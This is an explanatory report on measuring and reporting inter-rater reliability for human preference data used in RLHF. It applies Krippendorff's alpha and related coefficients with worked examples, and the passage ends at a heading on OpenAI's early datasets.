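# Reliability reporting for human preference data in AI alignment

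## Human preference data and the reliability tradition of content analysis

Human preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. AI companies use them to train models and to compare one model with another. Social scientists were collecting human judgments of texts long before language models existed. In content analysis, people read newspaper articles, speeches or advertisements and sort them into categories, and researchers draw conclusions from the counts. Content analysts hold that such data deserve trust only if other people following the same instructions would produce much the same data. They call this property reliability, and over several decades they have developed procedures, statistics and reporting rules for it.

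### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In a comparison, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest to a twelve-year-old, and a person, the rater, chooses the better one. Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's introductory book on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers often reduce these ratings to "A" or "B" before training.

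Developers go to this trouble because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, while people find it far easier to tell the better of two answers than to write a good one. From many comparisons, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. They adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices. In the usual form, if the two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

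1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. The developers then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. During the last step, the language model writes far more answers than the raters will read, and the reward model grades them by extrapolating from the comparisons it has. Careless or peculiar choices by the raters can therefore affect answers to prompts well beyond those they saw.

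By 2026, developers no longer need people to label every comparison, because a program can check some answers, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the required letter. They still need people for open-ended tasks such as explanation and advice, and for many questions of safety, such as whether a model was right to refuse a request. They also need people for evaluation, as on Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. And they need people to check AI judges, the language models that now do much of the comparing in place of human raters. These judges have reliability problems too. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on the self-inconsistency of AI judges, measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that content analysts devised for human raters.

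Outsiders know little about how human preference data is collected. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer hopes the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Model improvement is a sensible commercial test, but a content analyst would also want to know by then whether different raters would have produced the same data.

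### How content analysts make data by hand

Bernard Berelson's much-cited 1952 definition describes content analysis as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Klaus Krippendorff was the method's leading methodologist in later decades. He joined the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania in 1964, wrote a dissertation on content analysis in 1967, introduced his reliability coefficient alpha in the late 1960s, and published the textbook *Content Analysis* in 1980 (Annenberg School for Communication, 2023).

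*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) illustrates the procedure with an example in which researchers want to know how the main newspaper in a district treated the challenger in an election. They first choose the unit of analysis, one article, and four categories for how the article makes the challenger look: a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive, or a likely winner.

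Content analysts next write a codebook, the instructions that tell every rater (or "coder", in their terms) how to judge. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff says the codebook should contain definitions, examples, and mutually exclusive categories. The investigator should write it without referring to the texts that the raters will receive. For preference data, the codebook is whatever tells raters what "better" means and what to do when one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to read.

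The researchers then train the raters, let them practise, look at where they disagree, rewrite the codebook and try again. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a handbook chapter on labelling text for computational linguistics, describes the same cycle of writing, testing and revising guidelines until reliability is high enough to start full-scale labelling. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, recommend a formal pilot on about 30 units, then a second test on a sample from the study material itself, with at least 50 units or 10% of the whole and rarely more than 300. They recommend publishing the figure from the second test.

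Both tests depend on an overlap sample, a set of units that two or more raters judge independently. In the election example, the researchers drew 40 articles at random and had five trained raters judge them separately. Not every rater judged every article, so the test used 159 of a possible 200 judgements. Once the reliability figure is good enough, researchers can assign each remaining unit to a single rater, because the test has shown that the choice of rater makes little difference.

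Independence among raters is the requirement that researchers most easily violate. Krippendorff lists the ways they do so: choosing raters from a circle of acquaintances, choosing people with a stake in the result, letting raters discuss how to read the instructions, settling doubtful cases by consensus, or giving thorough but undocumented training. Each of these raises agreement without making the data easier for others to reproduce, because the agreement then comes from something outside the codebook.

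### What reliability covers

Krippendorff distinguishes three properties. Stability means that a rater judges the same unit the same way when they see it again later. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, means that different raters produce the same data when they work independently from the same instructions. Accuracy means that the data match a trusted standard. Evidence of accuracy is the strongest, but a trusted standard seldom exists, and a researcher who had one for all the material would not need raters. Evidence of stability is the weakest, because a rater can repeat the same misreading every time. Content analysts therefore mostly test reproducibility, and this is usually what they mean by "reliability" when they don't qualify the term.

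Reliability also differs from validity, which is whether the data measure what the researcher thinks they measure. According to Artstein, a labelling process that is not reproducible cannot be expected to give correct labels, but a reproducible one may still give wrong ones. Lambert lists several known biases in raters' choices, including a liking for long answers and for answers that flatter the user. If every rater always picked the longer answer, agreement would be perfect, but the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher.

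A test of reproducibility is only as good as the data that go into it, and Hayes and Krippendorff set conditions on those data before any statistic comes into play:

- All raters follow common instructions.
- They work independently of each other.
- The units are independent of one another, and the sample of them is random, or close to it, from the material whose reliability is in question.
- The raters are people of a kind that another researcher could find elsewhere.

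Some of these conditions are harder to meet with preference data than they look. In a conversation of several turns, the usual practice is to continue from whichever answer the rater chose. Two raters who choose differently at the first turn will never see the same second comparison, so the overlap sample covers only the first turn unless the developer fixes the conversation in advance. The later comparisons also depend on the earlier ones, which violates the condition on units. A company that has its own research staff judge the answers may well get high agreement, but that agreement measures reproducibility only among people who share the staff's background and habits.

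Random sampling can also yield too few examples of a rare category to test its reliability. Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, give the example of a study of crime news in which a properly drawn random sample contains only one story about domestic terrorism. One story cannot show whether raters apply that category consistently, and Krippendorff's remedy is to sample from each category separately. Dangerous requests could be just as rare in a large set of everyday prompts, so a developer who cares about safety would need to oversample them.

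### The thresholds 0.800 and 0.667

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance. It is 1 when reliability is perfect and 0 when the judgements bear no relation to the units, and it can fall below 0. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* reproduces the passage that people usually cite for acceptable values, from the 2004 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. In it, Krippendorff writes that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the "lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable.

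These reliability thresholds are conventions. Lombard and colleagues found rules of thumb but no established standard among methodologists. Nearly all accept 0.90, most accept 0.80 in most situations, and they disagree about lower values. Artstein reports that computational linguists also settled on 0.8, following Krippendorff.

The thresholds' exact values matter less than their purpose, which is to help a researcher decide whether data are good enough to support conclusions. The right threshold therefore depends on the consequences of those conclusions. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, which relays Krippendorff's later advice, calls for stricter criteria where a result could endanger someone's life. Agreement above chance is also not enough. Hayes and Krippendorff call that comparison irrelevant, since agreement can be well above chance while the data are still far too noisy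 to use. Their election example has an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95% probability that the true value lies below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it lies below 0.70. They call this "serious trouble" for a study that requires 0.80, but the risk is small for one that accepts 0.70.

Testing reliability against a threshold can require only a tiny share of a dataset with tens of thousands of comparisons. With two raters and four equally common categories, ATLAS.ti gives a minimum of 139 codings for a threshold of 0.800 at the 5% significance level, and 81 for 0.667. For a choice between two answers, each chosen about half the time, the same formula gives a little over 100 for the 0.800 threshold.

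It would, however, yield only one overall figure, which can mislead. Artstein describes a study in which four raters scored the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha over all replies was 0.786, which looks respectable. It was 0.794 for replies on the topic of the user's question, but 0.097, close to chance, for the evasive, off-topic replies that made up about half of the data. The raters could tell the two kinds of reply apart but agreed on little within the evasive kind. An overall alpha for a preference dataset that mixes programming questions with moral dilemmas could easily hide a similar gap.

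Some researchers reject both fixed thresholds and alpha itself. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, cite a controlled experiment from 2022 that compared reliability estimates with a known standard. Alpha tracked true reliability poorly (a squared correlation of about 0.31, against 0.84 for simple percent agreement), and it tracked the evenness of the categories almost as well as it tracked reliability. A fixed threshold would then favour studies whose categories are equally common. This objection is weaker for preference comparisons, because a developer who shuffles the order of the two answers will get a roughly even split between "first" and "second". It is much stronger for a lopsided label such as harmful against harmless.

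### What researchers should disclose, and what they did disclose

Readers can't apply any of this unless they are told how the reliability test was done and what it found. Lombard and colleagues therefore listed the minimum that every content analysis should report. It should describe the size of the overlap sample, how the researchers drew it, and how it relates to the full material. It should also state the number of raters, whether the researchers were among them, and how much each person coded. The remaining items are the reliability statistic and the reason for choosing it, the result for each variable separately, the approximate hours of training, how the researchers resolved disagreements, and where to obtain the codebook.

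They also list things to avoid, starting with reliance on percent agreement alone. Two people who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question will agree half the time. Chance agreement is even higher when one category is much more common than the other. In one of their examples, two raters each say "yes" to 90 units out of 100 and agree on 82. That is the number expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected statistic, is exactly zero.

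They examined 200 content analyses published in communication journals between 1994 and 1998. Only 137 (69%) reported anything about reliability, and even those left out a good deal.

| What a reader needs to know | Missing from (share of the 137 articles) |
|---|---|
| Amount of training | 86% |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 74% |
| Reliability of specific variables | 59% |
| Size of the overlap sample | 38% |
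| Number of raters in the reliability test | 9% |

Four of the 137 articles named Krippendorff's alpha. Lombard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have tested reliability well but described the test badly, though a reader then has no way of finding out. They followed the rules in their own study. Two of them independently coded 128 of the articles, and they reported the results for each variable, including some weak ones. For example, on whether an article stated the amount of training, the two coders agreed 94% of the time, but alpha was 0.66.

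Critics of the list wanted more rigour. Krippendorff (2004) responded in *Reliability in Content Analysis* that misconceptions about the statistics were widespread in the field, and made his own recommendations. Hayes and Krippendorff complained that Lombard and colleagues had not helped readers choose a statistic, and proposed using alpha in all cases. Lombard and colleagues advise against designs in which raters judge different but overlapping sets of units, whereas Hayes and Krippendorff consider alpha's ability to handle missing judgements a strength. This difference matters for preference data because a large, shifting pool of paid raters will nearly always leave some judgements missing.

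A later audit found limited progress. Lovejoy and colleagues studied 581 content analyses published in three leading communication journals between 1985 and 2010. Of these, 24% had no reliability check. Of the 441 that had one, 64% gave the number of units tested, 49% used a statistic that corrects for chance, 34% explained how they had selected the sample, and 27% gave a coefficient for every variable. Over the period, all three journals improved in reporting coefficients for every variable, but not in reporting how the sample was chosen. Lovejoy and colleagues suspect this is partly because textbooks give more advice on choosing a statistic than on drawing a sample. Content analysts themselves often failed to follow the norms that might be applied to AI datasets.

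### When the rater gives an opinion

The norms of content analysis carry over to preference data despite the difference in subject. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, says that alpha suits any situation in which the same objects are judged or measured at least twice, whatever the method. The norms also cover subjective judgement. Content analysts often code latent content that raters have to interpret, such as the tone of an article, and they treat the need for interpretation as a reason for more reliability testing.

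Reliability tests in content analysis assume that the judgement is about the text. For Hayes and Krippendorff, a reliability test is meant to show whether data reflect properties of the material that others could agree on, or the idiosyncrasies of whoever did the rating. Some preference data fit this assumption well. If the codebook tells raters to choose the answer with fewer factual errors, one choice is usually right, and a rater who makes the other has made a mistake. Often, though, raters are asked which answer they personally like better, and the chosen answer need not be correct in any absolute sense. One rater may like a joke in a reply about tax forms while another finds it irritating, and both have followed the instructions.

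In that case there is no trusted standard, so accuracy cannot be measured. Low reproducibility may mean that the raters were careless, that the codebook was vague, or that people simply differ, and some researchers want to preserve this last kind of disagreement as information. Stability still means what it did before. A rater who sees the same two answers a week later and reverses the choice is probably not reporting a settled opinion. If two raters make opposite choices and each repeats their own a week later, they probably hold settled opinions that differ.

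## How Krippendorff's alpha works on preference comparisons

The formula for Krippendorff's alpha is

alpha = 1 − Do / De

The observed disagreement, Do, is the share of pairs of judgements on the same comparison that differ. The expected disagreement, De, is the share that would differ if pairs were drawn at random from all the judgements, regardless of which comparison they came from.

### Ten comparisons by hand

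Suppose two raters judge the same ten comparisons. Both choose answer A on four of them, both choose B on three, and they differ on the other three. The observed disagreement is 3 out of 10, or 0.30.

For De, count the labels in the hat. The four joint choices of A supply eight A labels, the three joint choices of B supply six B labels, and the three disagreements add three of each. That makes 11 A labels and 9 B labels, 20 in all. The chance of drawing an A and then a B is 11/20 × 9/19, and the chance of a B and then an A is the same, so

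De = 2 × 11 × 9 / (20 × 19) = 0.521

alpha = 1 − 0.30 / 0.521 = 0.42

The 19 appears because the second label is drawn without putting the first one back. This correction raises alpha from 0.39 to 0.42 here but makes no visible difference with thousands of comparisons.

Agreement of 70% corresponds to an alpha of 0.42, far below the customary threshold of 0.80. It means the raters' agreement is only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, two observers sort ten items into 0s and 1s and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 labels are 0s, they would agree on more than half of the items by chance, so alpha is only 0.095.

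### Converting percent agreement into alpha

When raters use two options equally often and there are many comparisons, De is very close to 0.5. Write A for percent agreement as a fraction, so that Do is 1 − A. Then

alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − A) / 0.5 = 2A − 1

By this formula raters must agree on 90% of comparisons to reach an alpha of 0.80, and on about 83% to reach 0.667.

Data from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check the shortcut. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 comparisons between long research reports written by AI systems. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, so the shortcut gives 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428. Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of alpha, was also 0.428. With almost 17,000 judgements, alpha would differ from Fleiss'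 kappa only in the fifth decimal place.

A reader can therefore estimate alpha from a published percentage without seeing any raw labels, provided that raters had two options, used them about equally, and the percentage is the share of rater pairs that agreed. The last condition is easy to miss. Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8% of comparisons, and anyone who put that number into the formula would get 0.16. When three raters split two to one, one pair in three still agrees, so the right conversion is 57.8 + 42.2/3, or 71.9%. (That is half a point above the 71.4% they report, a small gap they don't explain.)

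Alpha also depends on which comparisons the raters see. For this dataset, the developers generated several reports per question and kept the best two, because comparisons with an obviously bad report are uninformative. This is a sensible way to build training data, but it lowers agreement, so the same 16 experts would have had a higher alpha on randomly paired reports without judging any better.

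### Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Many papers report a coefficient related to alpha, and these coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement. Scott's pi (1955) is for two raters. It pools their labels as alpha does but omits the small-sample correction, so it gives 0.39 on the ten comparisons. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two raters. In its usual form, it requires the same number of raters on every item and handles only unordered categories.

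Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater picks each answer. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. The first picks the answer shown first 70 times, and the second picks it only 30 times. They agree on 50 comparisons, as many as coin tosses would produce on average, so pi is 0 and alpha is 0.005. But Cohen's kappa is 0.14, because chance agreement for raters with these opposite habits is only 42%. Hayes and Krippendorff object to this feature above all. A consistent difference between raters is evidence against the data, but for a given level of observed agreement, it raises Cohen's kappa.

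For most preference comparisons, the choice of coefficient matters little. Zhao and colleagues, who criticize alpha, simulated 2,000 cases with two categories, each making up between 45% and 55% of the labels. Alpha, pi, Cohen's kappa and two other coefficients were statistically indistinguishable. Their values differ when one label is much more common than the other.

### When almost every label is "safe"

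Now take two raters who label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both say "safe" on 90, they never both say "unsafe", and they differ on ten. Agreement is 90%. There are 190 "safe" labels in the hat and 10 "unsafe" ones, so

De = 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199) = 0.0955

alpha = 1 − 0.10 / 0.0955 = −0.05

Many people find this absurd, and Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a similar case in which two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet objects that pi and kappa compute chance agreement as though every rating might have been a guess. In Gwet's account, raters usually know the answer and guess only when unsure, so chance agreement can come only from the guesses.

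Nobody can see which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly raters use the labels. If p is the share of "safe" labels, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as one label's share approaches 100%. A guess between two options produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement is half the estimate, or 2p(1 − p). Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is (A − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p)). For the 100 safety labels, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

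| Coefficient | Source of the chance estimate | Ten comparisons, 70% agreement | 100 safety labels, 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | Number of options | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Scott's pi | Pooled labels | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own labels | 0.40 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, corrected for sample size | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Estimated share of guesses | 0.41 | 0.89 |

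(Cohen's kappa has a range because it depends on which rater said what when they differed.)

Gwet supports the argument with simulations in which 95% of cases are positive. When both raters guessed 5% of the time, pi and kappa were 32% to 40% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But the simulated raters are either certain and correct or guess between the two categories with equal probability, which is what AC1 assumes. The simulations don't include raters who confidently misread the codebook.

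In reply, Krippendorff defines zero alpha as the point where raters cannot tell the units apart, or might as well be drawing labels from the common pool. By that definition the safety result is correct, because the raters used the label "unsafe" ten times and the other rater never confirmed it. Krippendorff has also argued that data with so little variation contain very little information about reliability, whatever the coefficient. The example supports this, since adding five answers that both raters call unsafe raises alpha from −0.05 to 0.45. Zhao and colleagues report that Krippendorff has conceded in a published exchange that alpha measures only reliability, not agreement. They regard this as fatal because most researchers treat the two as the same.

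Krippendorff has the better case for safety labels. Developers collect these labels to find unsafe answers, and "unsafe" labels that no second rater confirms are useless for that, however often the raters agree that other answers are harmless. Still, an alpha of −0.05 from ten "unsafe" labels is weak evidence that the raters are bad. It mostly means that the test needs more unsafe answers. Replacing alpha with AC1 would hide this problem, and even Zhao and colleagues warn that AC1 is popular partly because it produces higher numbers.

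Preference data can be skewed too, depending on how someone codes the labels. Suppose every comparison sets a new model against an old one, raters prefer the new model 80% of the time, and pairs of raters agree on 70% of comparisons. If the labels are "first answer" and "second answer", in shuffled order, they split evenly and alpha is 0.40. If the labels are "new" and "old", De is 0.32 and alpha is 0.06 for the same judgements. The first alpha counts the raters' shared preference for the new model as agreement beyond chance, while the second treats it as part of chance agreement and measures whether raters agree on the exceptions, which they barely do. A developer fitting a reward model would want the first figure, but someone who wants to know which prompts the new model handles worse needs the second.

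### Graded preferences and ties

When raters also record how strong their preference is, some disagreements are worse than others. Alpha accounts for this by weighting each disagreement by a squared distance. For unordered (nominal) labels, every mismatch has a distance of 1. For numbers with equal steps (interval data), the distance is the difference between them. For ranks (ordinal data), it is the number of ratings that fall between the two ranks, plus half the ratings at each of those ranks.

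Hayes and Krippendorff use ordinal alpha for their election example, which has a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. A mismatch between the two extremes weighs about eight and a half times as much as one between the two lowest steps. The raters matched exactly about 63% of the time, and about 95% of their mismatches were between neighbouring steps. Ordinal alpha gives these smaller mismatches less weight, so it is 0.76, while nominal alpha is 0.48. The higher figure is legitimate if the analysis that follows uses the order of the steps.

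Developers often collect preferences on a graded scale but keep only the "A" or "B", so alpha computed on the original ratings may not describe agreement on the labels they use. Consider 100 comparisons on a four-step scale: A clearly better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B clearly better. Two raters agree completely on the 50 clear cases, 25 in each direction. On the other 50, both say "slightly" but each picks a side by tossing a coin, and they choose opposite sides 25 times. Those opposite choices are only one step apart on the scale, so ordinal alpha is 0.90. When the labels are reduced to A or B, agreement is 75% and alpha is 0.50. The developer should report the alpha of 0.50, because the reward model will be trained on the A-or-B labels.

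Weighted kappa handles graded labels for two raters in a similar way. With squared weights, it is equivalent to the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than the raters. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), a paper introducing a statistics package, shows that alpha with squared differences estimates the same quantity under a standard model of numerical ratings. Weighted kappa and alpha are therefore roughly comparable, as long as both use squared weights.

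If raters can declare ties and use all three labels (A, B and tie) equally, De is two thirds, so 70% agreement gives an alpha of 0.55 instead of the 0.40 it gives with two equally used labels. Agreement percentages from interfaces with and without a tie button are therefore not comparable. Treating a tie as a third unordered label also counts "A" against "tie" as the same disagreement as "A" against "B", whereas an ordinal alpha places the tie between them. Dropping ties is worse, because raters are most likely to declare a tie when the answers are close, so the comparisons that remain will be the easy ones.

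### Missing judgements and margins of error

When some judgements are missing, alpha uses the pairs that exist. In Krippendorff's example, four observers label 12 units and 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One unit has only one label, so it forms no pairs and drops out. Each of the others counts in proportion to its number of labels. If a developer obtained second opinions on 2% of comparisons, alpha measures agreement on that 2%, and the result applies to the rest only if the 2% was a fair sample. A developer who calls in extra raters only when the first two disagree gives contested comparisons extra weight, which lowers alpha.

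In a small sample, a single unit can change alpha substantially. In Krippendorff's 12-unit example, the four observers gave one unit four different labels. Hughes computes that removing that unit would raise alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. The 95% interval for the full example runs from 0.46 to 1.

Such intervals usually come from bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the data at random with replacement, recomputing alpha, repeating this thousands of times, and taking the middle 95% of the results. The interval depends on what one draws. Hayes and Krippendorff drew pairs of judgements, 239 at a time, to get their interval of 0.71 to 0.81. Hughes draws whole items with all their judgements, which performed well in simulations. The bootstrap that Krippendorff recommends gave intervals that were far too narrow, with nominal 95% intervals containing the true value as little as 74% of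 the time. The interval for the election example is probably too narrow as well, because several pairs from one article are not independent evidence.

When raters choose two options equally often, the standard error of alpha is approximately 2√(A(1 − A)/N), based on a variance formula in Gwet, where A is the agreement rate and N is the number of comparisons, each judged by two raters. At 70% agreement, alpha is 0.40 plus or minus 0.18 (two standard errors) with 100 comparisons, and plus or minus 0.06 with 1,000. All of these methods treat the raters as fixed. Lv and colleagues report a narrow interval of 0.412 to 0.444, but a different set of 16 experts could easily produce an alpha outside it.

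### Is human agreement a ceiling for reward models?

Simple algebra shows that a model trained on experts' preference labels can predict those labels more accurately than the experts agree with each other. Lv and colleagues make the common argument that it can't. Their experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which they call a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their own system predicts 65.68% of held-out labels correctly, so they conclude that it has closed most of the gap and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous comparisons.

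If a share m of the rater pool prefers the more popular answer in a comparison, a model that always picks that answer will match a randomly chosen rater with probability m. No model given only the comparison can do better. Two randomly chosen raters match if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which has probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is 0.8, the model matches a rater 80% of the time, while two raters match each other only 68% of the time. Raters do worse than the model because they sometimes hold the minority view.

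To extend this to a whole dataset, write u = 2m − 1 for the popular answer's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Let M be the best achievable accuracy against single labels. A little rearranging gives

2M − 1 = the average of u

2A − 1 = the average of u²

(The second line is also a handy interpretation of alpha on evenly split comparisons: it is the average squared lead.)

Since u is between 0 and 1, u² is never larger than u. So M is at least A, and the two are equal only if every comparison is either unanimous or an even split. At the other end, the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so (2M − 1)² is at most 2A − 1. Solving for M gives

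A ≤ M ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

M reaches the upper end when every comparison is equally hard.

When raters agree 71.4% of the time, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is between 71% and 83%. At the lower end, raters are unanimous on 42.8% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest, so the best model gets all of the first group right and half of the second. At the upper end, every comparison splits the raters 83 to 17. Human agreement is therefore the lowest value this ceiling can have, and a reward model that exceeds it isn't necessarily cheating or overfitted.

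The best possible score may be higher still here, because the dataset's labels are majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy than single labels. If every comparison splits 83 to 17, a majority of three picks the popular answer 92% of the time, so the range for the best possible score becomes 71% to 92%. The system's 65.68% is then between 37% and 73% of the way from coin-tossing to the best possible score, so a better model may be able to score much higher.

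More data of the same kind won't show where in the range the ceiling lies. With three raters per comparison, the share of unanimous votes depends only on the average of u², which is already known from the pairwise agreement. A fourth rater would add a little information, since all four would agree on 50% of comparisons if the ceiling is at the lower end of the range and 47% if it is at the upper end. Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, so the comparisons were not all equally hard, but topic differences of that size barely lower the upper limit.

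All of this assumes that the model isn't told who the rater is. Suppose half the raters always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one. Two random raters agree half the time, alpha is about 0, and no model can predict a random rater's choice better than chance. But a model given the rater's identity could be right every time. Low agreement here would limit only a model that uses a single ranking for everyone.

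### One rater, or the average of several

Alpha normally describes a single rater: how well one person's judgement would stand in for another's. Many datasets use an aggregate label instead, and Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who do this should report the reliability of the aggregate as well. For averages, the Spearman-Brown formula from 1910 gives the answer. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

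kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A single-rater value of 0.45 becomes 0.77 with four raters and 0.80 with five. The formula is for the intraclass correlation, but it also works for choices between two options coded as 0 and 1, because the squared difference is then 1 for every mismatch, as in nominal alpha.

| Percent agreement | Alpha for one rater | Best accuracy against single labels | Raters needed for an average to reach 0.80 |
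|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60–72% | 16 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 65–77% | 10 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 70–82% | 6 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 75–85% | 4 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 80–89% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 90–95% | 1 |

Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair from online workers. Alpha between the two new sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. In the original data, the figures were 0.590 and 0.950. Reporting only the alpha for single ratings would make a very reliable dataset look mediocre.

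Reliability is harder to calculate for majority votes than for averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula for it, and recommend repeating the whole collection or simulating repeats by resampling. The model from the ceiling calculation does give limits. For the research reports, with a single-rater value of 0.428, the reliability would be 0.69 for the average of three experts and between 0.43 and 0.71 for their majority vote. The low end is the case where every comparison is either unanimous or a coin toss. Voting doesn't improve reliability in that case, because the unanimous comparisons didn't need it and the majority of three coin tosses is as random as one toss. An average would at least record that a vote was two to one. This is a practical reason to publish vote counts instead of winners, even for someone with no interest in why raters disagree.

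High reliability for an average doesn't mean that the raters agree. If single-rater reliability is above 0, the reliability of the average will reach 0.80 with enough raters. When single-rater reliability is 0.10, this takes 36 raters, and the result is a precise measurement of the average opinion of a group that agrees on very little. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both single-rater reliability and the reliability of the average, but leave open whether the usual thresholds should apply to the latter.

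A benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers shows how much the two levels can differ. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, inserted an advertisement at one of four positions in the answer, and had 12 students and researchers compare the versions. They report a split-half reliability for overall preference of 0.975 when the advertisement was labelled as sponsored and 0.966 when it wasn't. They divided the conversations at random into two halves, estimated from each half how much people like each of the four positions, correlated the two sets of four estimates, and applied the Spearman-Brown formula. Each set is estimated from hundreds of comparisons. The results are good evidence that people on average dislike advertisements at the top of an answer.

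The split-half values don't measure whether two people would make the same choice in a given comparison. The benchmark has 18,576 judgements, exactly one per comparison and question, so nobody can compute alpha from it. Ai and colleagues caution that the split-half values are not a ceiling on model performance. Their best model predicts individual labels (A, B or tie) correctly 51% to 56% of the time, but unless several people judge the same comparisons, we can't tell whether that is poor or close to the best possible.

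### Disagreement that a model can learn

Averaging helps only with disagreement that is random. Reidsma and Carletta tested what this means for machine learning in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 artificial examples with known correct labels (five possible labels, predicted from one feature), then corrupted the labels to imitate human raters at every level of Cohen's kappa from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones.

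In Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, the network performed well even at very low kappa when the errors were random. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test data. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy because the test labels had the same fault. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature very strongly predicted the label. It happened at commonly accepted values when the relationship was moderate or strong, and could happen even above 0.8 when it was weak. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can ensure that data is safe for machine learning.

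The same thing would happen with a reward model. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A, but slips of attention flip a fifth of all choices at random. The labels then favour A by 74 to 26. The score gap a reward model would learn shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher, and more data will make the estimate more precise.

If two answers are equally good, but 30% of raters always choose the longer one while the rest choose at random, the longer answer wins 65% of the time and the reward model learns to give it an extra 0.6 points. Adding raters from the same pool only makes that 0.6 estimate more precise. The model will also predict 65% of held-out labels correctly, which looks like skill at predicting quality. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't protect against this error, because it counts anything the raters share as signal.

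The preference for longer responses is an error only if the codebook required annotators to ignore length, but a developer may not want a model that caters to that preference in either case.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether two raters' labels are related on the items where they disagree. This test is useless with two options, because every disagreement consists of one A and one B. A developer can instead look at what the chosen answers have in common. If one rater picked the longer answer in 80 of 100 disagreements with a colleague, the disagreement is systematic, and a reward model is likely to learn the pattern. This check requires raw labels with an identifier for each rater.

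## OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT data: percent agreement among screened raters

OpenAI built two of the first large collections of human preference data for language models. The 2020 collection records choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The 2022 collection records rankings of answers to customers' requests, and OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In both projects, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. OpenAI had chosen and trained these raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the figure describes agreement among screened raters, though researchers still quote it as normal.

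### Teaching raters to judge summaries

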